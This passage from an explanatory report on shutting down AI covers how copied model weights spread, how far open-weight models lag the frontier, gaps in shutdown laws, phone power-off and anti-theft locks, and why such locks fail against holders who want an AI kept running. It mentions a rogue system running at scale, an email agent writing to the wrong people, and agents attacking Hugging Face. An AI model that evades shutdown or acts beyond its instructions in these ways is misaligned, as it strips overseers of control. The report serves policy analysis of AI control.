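If the identity checks and security fixes slowed the growth from 100% a week to 25%, the authorities would need to find only a fifth of the copies each week to keep the number steady. But the growth model assumes that every copy is running and might be found. A copy of the weights on an unplugged drive uses no power and sends no messages, and its owner can load it again years later.

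The paper lists some drastic ideas for further research on stopping a system that has spread widely across personal computers: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyber weapons that reach a very large number of machines. It doesn't claim that any of them would work. A regional blackout would stop most desktops at once, but it would endanger people who depend on electric medical equipment. Laptops would keep running until their batteries ran out, and some desktops would restart by themselves when the power came back.

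It is much easier to act before anyone can download the weights. The paper rates the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers as low in readiness, its category for ideas that lack a working prototype, but it finds no technological obstacle to limiting the release of open-weight models with dangerous abilities.

That would have drawbacks too. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

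Barnett and Scher (2025) pose this problem as a research question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: "What level of AI proliferation would render an Off Switch infeasible?" Their off switch is the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI development is likely to end in human extinction unless governments intervene. The question is useful even to people who don't share that view. It suggests that before a release, a developer or government could test whether anyone could still stop the model once it had spread.

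Barnett and Scher leave the question open, and the answer probably isn't a single number of copies. A thousand copies in ten data centres would be easier to stop than a hundred in private homes. It also matters whether the copies spread by themselves and whether their owners want to keep them. If a model misbehaves in a way that annoys its users, many will switch it off without being ordered to.

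### How far local models trail the frontier

The risk from local copies depends on what they can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives these as its latest estimates of how far they trail the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private:

| Models compared with the closed frontier | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
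| Best open-weight models, overall | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Models that fit on one consumer graphics card | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The first figure comes from an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The true gap is probably larger, because AI companies sometimes don't release their most capable models.

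Government testers have reached broadly similar conclusions about cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

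The consumer figure is the most relevant to home computers. Epoch AI based it on models that run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost less than $2,500. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1, a hosted model that needs a data centre, had scored 75% seven months earlier. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The estimate is also more than a year old. If the same lag still applied, a gaming PC in December 2026 could match the best hosted models available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026, but this is an extrapolation.

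A model well below the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Do the largest models still need a data centre?

One reply is that home computers can't run the models that matter most, so controls on data centres would be enough. Memory is the main obstacle. A model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, needs 16 gigabytes if each parameter takes 4 bits. It fits on an RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, or sixteen such cards, before counting working memory.

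However, the obstacle is smaller than these figures suggest, because many large models use only part of their weights at each step. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but activates only 22 billion at a time, according to Epoch AI. Someone running it can keep most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper, and accept slower answers. The delay may not matter if they leave an agent running overnight to look for a software flaw.

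Data-centre hardware can be installed elsewhere. A server with eight accelerators, enough to run one copy of a large model, draws about 12 kilowatts. A small company could run it in an office with upgraded wiring and cooling.

Smaller models also keep catching up to larger ones. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 itself is too large for the card, so he expects a new, more efficient model to reach that level. This is one speaker's forecast, though he calls it conservative. If he is right, controls limited to data centres would contain a given ability for only a year or two after an open-weight model first reached it.

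The reply is much stronger when the danger depends on scale. Running 10,000 copies of an agent, at eight accelerators each, would take 80,000 accelerators and about 120 megawatts, which only a very large data centre or several smaller ones could supply. Training a new frontier model also takes a data centre. Physical stops in data centres could therefore prevent a rogue system from running at that scale, but not one person from using one copy to write an attack.

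### Local uses that existing proposals leave out

The shutdown proposals of 2026 are mostly about hosted models and large sites, and several kinds of local use fall outside them:

- **A person running a downloaded model at home.** H.R. 9917 exempts personal use, and no home comes near the British threshold of 1 megawatt.
- **A company running an open-weight model for its own staff.** The American bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others, and the British threshold for a private site is 10 megawatts.
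- **A large fleet of edge servers.** Five thousand servers of 400 watts draw 2 megawatts in total, but each site is far below the threshold.
- **A botnet.** An order needs a recipient, and the owners of hijacked computers don't know that they are running anything.

Chip licences would not close these gaps soon, because the designs are for new data-centre accelerators and could not be added to graphics cards people already own. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework, under which the government reviews some closed models for cyber risk, does not so far cover open-weight models.

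One good reason to leave personal computers alone is that a remote stop for every PC would give whoever controlled or stole it power over hospitals, newspapers and private homes. The halting paper supports far stricter controls on AI than any of these bills, but it would still exempt consumer computers if possible, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computing power. It also warns that regulating dangerous AI after developers have built and deployed it would take much more invasive measures and might be impossible.

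## Smartphones

A smartphone is harder to force off than a PC, because holding down the power button restarts many phones instead of leaving them off, and the battery is usually sealed inside. Unlike most PCs, though, phones have a lock that the owner can apply from anywhere. The lock works through software, so it isn't a physical stop, but more people have used it than any other kill switch.

### What the buttons cut

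To shut down a recent iPhone, the user holds the side button and a volume button, then drags a slider. The operating system closes the apps and turns off the main processor. If the screen has frozen, the user can force a restart by pressing volume up, then volume down, then holding the side button until the Apple logo appears. Many Android phones restart when the user holds the power button for up to 30 seconds. A forced restart interrupts a model running on the phone, but any AI feature that loads at startup starts again. To keep the phone off, the user must then shut it down normally.

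Some of a phone's smaller chips stay on after a shutdown. *Evil Never Sleeps* (2022), a security study, found that most of an iPhone's wireless chips keep running so that the owner can find the phone if it is lost. BGR's *How 'Find My Phone' Still Works Even When Your Battery Is Dead* reports that this works on the iPhone 11 and later models. When the battery runs low, the phone enters a power reserve mode that also keeps some payment, travel and access cards working, but Apple's security guide notes that these cards don't work after an ordinary shutdown.

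| What happened | AI on the phone | Location signal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner shut the phone down | Stops | Up to 24 hours | Off |
| The battery ran low | Stops | Up to 5 hours | On |

The wireless chips have far too little memory to run a language model, so shutting down the phone stops its AI. However, a hacked phone may still transmit after shutdown. Researchers have shown that someone who already controlled an iPhone could load malware onto its Bluetooth chip that would run while the phone was off.

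### Which AI runs on the phone

Phone makers use small models on the device for jobs such as transcribing speech and summarising notifications. A model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.5 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which fits in a phone with 8 gigabytes. Harder requests and almost everything typed into a chatbot app go to a data centre.

The user can find out which AI features run on the phone by turning on aeroplane mode, checking that Wi-Fi is off, and seeing which features still work.

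| Action | Model on the phone | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on aeroplane mode | Keeps running | Receives nothing more from the phone, but can finish a task already under way |
| Switch the phone off | Stops | Can finish a task already under way |
| The provider withdraws the hosted model | Keeps running | Stops answering |

Suppose someone asks a hosted agent to reply to their emails and then sees it writing to the wrong people. If the agent operates the phone's apps, switching the phone off stops it. If the provider's servers connect directly to the email account, the agent can carry on without the phone. The owner then has to cancel its access to the account, either from another device or by switching the phone back on.

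### Sealed batteries and the EU rules

Many older phones had a back cover that came off by hand, so the owner could take out the battery. This cut power to every chip, including the ones that report the phone's location, whatever the software was doing. The owner of a sealed phone has to rely on its buttons or wait for the battery to run down. A 15 watt-hour battery would last about three hours if the phone drew 5 watts while running a model.

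The EU's Batteries Regulation will not necessarily bring back the removable phone battery. From 18 February 2027, Article 11 will require most products with portable batteries to let the user remove and replace them, but the European Commission's *Commission guidelines to facilitate the harmonised application of provisions on the removability* (2025) explain that a separate law on the design of phones and tablets takes precedence for those products.

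That law, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1670* (2023), has applied since June 2025 and gives phone makers a choice. They can fit a battery that a person with no repair experience can replace, using basic tools or none. Or they can leave the job to someone with repair skills, if the phone meets all of these conditions:

- The battery keeps at least 83% of its rated capacity after 500 full charges.
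- It keeps at least 80% after 1,000 full charges.
- The phone is dust-tight and survives half an hour under a metre of water.

In *Overlapping EU regulations fueled confusion over smartphone batteries* (2026), a fact-check of viral claims about the rules, Annie Lab searched the EU's product database and found that most current flagship phones from Apple, Samsung and other large brands probably qualify for the second option. It also found sealed-battery phones whose specifications didn't appear to meet the conditions. When asked about them, the EU's public enquiry service said it couldn't assess particular models.

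Right to Repair Europe, a campaign group, calls the exemption a missed opportunity. The group is concerned with repairs, and even the first option is of little use for an emergency stop. The regulation's "basic tools" include screwdrivers, tweezers and a prying lever, and a maker can glue the battery in if it supplies enough new glue with the spare. A battery can count as replaceable even if removing it takes ten minutes, which is much slower than holding down a button.

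Article 11 also exempts other devices from having a user-removable battery where safety or data integrity depends on a permanent connection, as in a pacemaker or a payment terminal. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2026 on supplementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (2026) would let makers of some wearable devices leave battery removal to professionals where safety requires it. Its examples of wearables include smart glasses and smartwatches, which increasingly have AI assistants, but it doesn't list smartphones.

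### Switches for radios, cameras and microphones

A few phones have switches that cut the power to particular parts. Purism's Librem 5 has three on its side: one for the mobile modem, one for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and one for the cameras and microphone. Turning off all three also disables satellite positioning and the motion sensors. PINE64's PinePhone has a row of tiny switches under its back cover, with separate ones for the front and rear cameras. Both phones also have removable batteries.

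Aeroplane mode relies on software to turn the radios off, so malware could show the aeroplane symbol and keep transmitting. A hardware switch prevents the transmission, but the processor, memory and storage stay on. A model on the phone can keep analysing files it already has and save the results. It can send them when the owner turns the radios back on, or could send them sooner through a USB cable.

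The switches on the Librem 5 and PinePhone can cut off a hosted model or stop an assistant from listening, but they can't stop a model running on the phone. A Librem 5 owner can reach the switches in a second or two, but a PinePhone owner has to take the cover off first.

### The anti-theft laws

In May 2014, Minnesota became the first US state to pass a "kill switch" law for phones. California's governor signed a stricter law, SB 962, that August. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate's *SB 962* (2014) analysis.

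| | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|
| Phones covered | New smartphones made from 1 July 2015 and sold in the state | The same |
| What each phone needs | Free anti-theft software, already installed or available to download | A way to make its main functions unusable to an unauthorised person |
| Initial setup | No requirement to turn the protection on | The phone must prompt the owner to turn it on |
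| Factory reset | No requirement | The lock must survive it |

Minnesota's rule is so loose that it doesn't require a kill switch, according to MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014). The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025), which contains the current text, still doesn't specify what the software must do. But the state also made stolen phones harder to sell. Dealers can't pay cash for used phones and must record the seller's identification, according to Security Magazine's *Minnesota enacts nation's first law requiring smartphone kill switch*.

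Campaigners had wanted a "hard" switch. Minnesota chose a "soft" one, which the rightful owner can reverse, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*. California's lock must also be reversible. Reversibility makes people more willing to use the lock, because someone who locks a missing phone and then finds it can unlock it.

In California, the owner or someone the owner has authorised can trigger the lock. A government agency that wants to use the lock to interrupt someone's service must follow a separate state law, which normally requires a court order. The California Legislature's *SB 962* (2014) also lets the owner turn the protection off, on the sole condition that it is clear to them what they are giving up.

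A locked phone must still be able to call 911 and receive emergency alerts, because the law excludes these from the "essential features" that the lock disables (LegalFina, *Section § 22760*). A kill switch for an AI device in the home could make similar exceptions, such as leaving a smoke alarm working.

### How the lock survives a factory reset

A factory reset erases the owner's data and settings, so a lock stored among them would disappear too. Apple avoids this by keeping the record of ownership on its own servers. Its system, Activation Lock, works like this:

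1. The owner signs in to an Apple account and turns on the feature that finds lost devices. Apple's servers link the phone to the account.
2. After a theft, the owner signs in on another device and marks the phone as lost. The servers send it a command to lock.
3. The thief resets the phone. Before anyone can use it again, it has to contact Apple's servers for permission to activate.
4. The servers refuse unless somebody enters the owner's password or the phone's passcode.

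The second step is a stop signal, and the third and fourth withhold permission. Requiring permission is the stronger protection, because it works on a reset phone even if the owner never noticed the theft or the command never arrived. Unlike the chip licences that Petrie proposes, the permission doesn't expire. The phone needs it only once after each reset, so a failure of Apple's servers wouldn't stop phones already in use.

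An owner can lock a phone remotely with just a password, without having to convince a guard or a landlord, and the company can serve any number of owners with the same system. However, someone who steals the password can misuse the lock. In May 2014, an attacker used stolen account details to lock iPhones and iPads in Australia and demanded money to release them.

### Whether theft fell

In June 2014, the Secure Our Smartphones Initiative, a group of officials campaigning for kill switches, reported encouraging early figures comparing thefts in the six months before and after Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. Samsung's phones had no equivalent for most of that time.

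| City | iPhones | Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Down 38% | Up 12% |
| London | Down 24% | Up 3% |

In February 2015, officials announced that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple's change, and that smartphone thefts in London had halved. A Consumer Reports survey estimated that thieves stole 2.1 million phones from Americans in 2014, down from 3.1 million in 2013.

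All these figures come from before July 2015, when the two state laws took effect. They are evidence about Apple's lock, which the company introduced under political pressure, though no law required it. The effect of the laws is hard to measure because the large makers put the same software on phones everywhere, including in states without such a law, such as Nevada, which leaves no good comparison group.

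Crime might also have been falling for other reasons, such as better policing. The comparison with Samsung counts against this, since better policing should have reduced thefts of both brands. But some thieves may simply have switched from iPhones to Samsung phones, in which case the gap between the brands exaggerates the benefit. Suppose San Francisco had 1,000 iPhone thefts and 500 Samsung thefts in the first six months. Applying the percentages in the table, these would become 620 and 560, so total thefts would have fallen by 21%, compared with 38% for iPhones alone. Changes in the popularity of each brand could also have affected the figures. The officials who published the figures wanted the laws to pass.

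The lock probably reduced theft at first, though by less than the iPhone figures suggest. The improvement didn't last everywhere. London's police recorded about 80,000 phone thefts in 2024, up from about 64,000 in 2023, although nearly every new smartphone had a lock by then.

The share of owners who use the lock matters as much as how well it works, because a thief usually can't tell which phones have it. Suppose a working phone sells for €300 and a locked one for €80 in parts. If 20% of owners use the lock, a stolen phone is worth €256 on average. If 90% use it, the average falls to €102. This is a good argument for California's prompt during setup over Minnesota's optional download, since many people never look for a feature they haven't been shown.

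### What thieves do instead

A thief can keep the lock command from reaching a phone by turning on aeroplane mode or wrapping the phone in foil. California's law requires the lock to work only after the command has been "successfully communicated to the smartphone" (Plural Policy, *SB 962*, 2014). If the thief snatched the phone while it was unlocked, everything on it stays accessible until the screen locks by itself.

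Google has since partly addressed this problem on Android. A feature introduced in 2024 can lock the screen shortly after a phone goes offline, so cutting the connection can trigger the lock. A robot's wireless pendant works in a similar way, stopping the machine when the signal is lost. The designers could make the Android feature sensitive because the owner needs only a few seconds to unlock the phone after a false alarm.

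Other thieves watch someone type a passcode in a bar and then take the phone. With the passcode, they could change the owner's Apple password and turn off Activation Lock within minutes. Since January 2024, Apple has offered a setting that requires a face or fingerprint scan for such changes. If the phone is away from familiar places, the setting also requires an hour's delay and a second scan. The delay gives the owner time to use another device to mark the phone as lost.

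A thief who can't unlock a phone can still sell its screen and cameras. Makers can reduce this trade by pairing parts with a particular phone, so that a stolen screen doesn't work fully in another one. But pairing gets in the way of legitimate repairs. The EU's phone rules therefore require makers to give repairers the software needed to install paired parts, but let makers ask for the owner's authorisation first. By September 2027, the Commission has to consider whether to ban pairing altogether, which would help repair shops but might also help thieves.

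### Whether the lock could stop an AI system

The phone lock would also work well for stolen AI equipment, because a company that owns delivery robots or edge servers, like a phone's owner, wants them to stop working for a thief. The maker could keep a record of the buyer and refuse to activate a machine that someone had reset without permission, leaving the thief with only its parts to use or sell.

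A phone lock works much less well against someone who wants the AI to run than against a thief. It relies on the phone's owner to turn it on, keep it up to date and report the theft. Someone holding a dangerous AI device would do none of these things, and a law like California's would let them turn the lock off on the first day. Nvidia rejects the comparison between phone locks and a kill switch in its chips because phone features are optional and under the user's control.

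A phone thief also has to bring the phone back online eventually, because few people will buy a phone that can't make calls. A PC running an open-weight model is still useful offline, so its holder may never connect it and give the maker a chance to refuse activation. Even if the PC had an activation lock, the holder could often get around it by installing a different operating system, which most phones prevent.

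A lock that worked against an unwilling holder would have to be compulsory, hard to remove and regularly renewed. It would be much more like the usage licences proposed for chips than like a phone lock.

Locking a phone also doesn't necessarily stop the computation on it. The processor stays on so that the phone can report its location and respond to the owner, and a model could keep running while the screen is locked. A remote erase removes the apps and any model weights the user has downloaded, but the erase command, like the lock command, has to reach the phone first.
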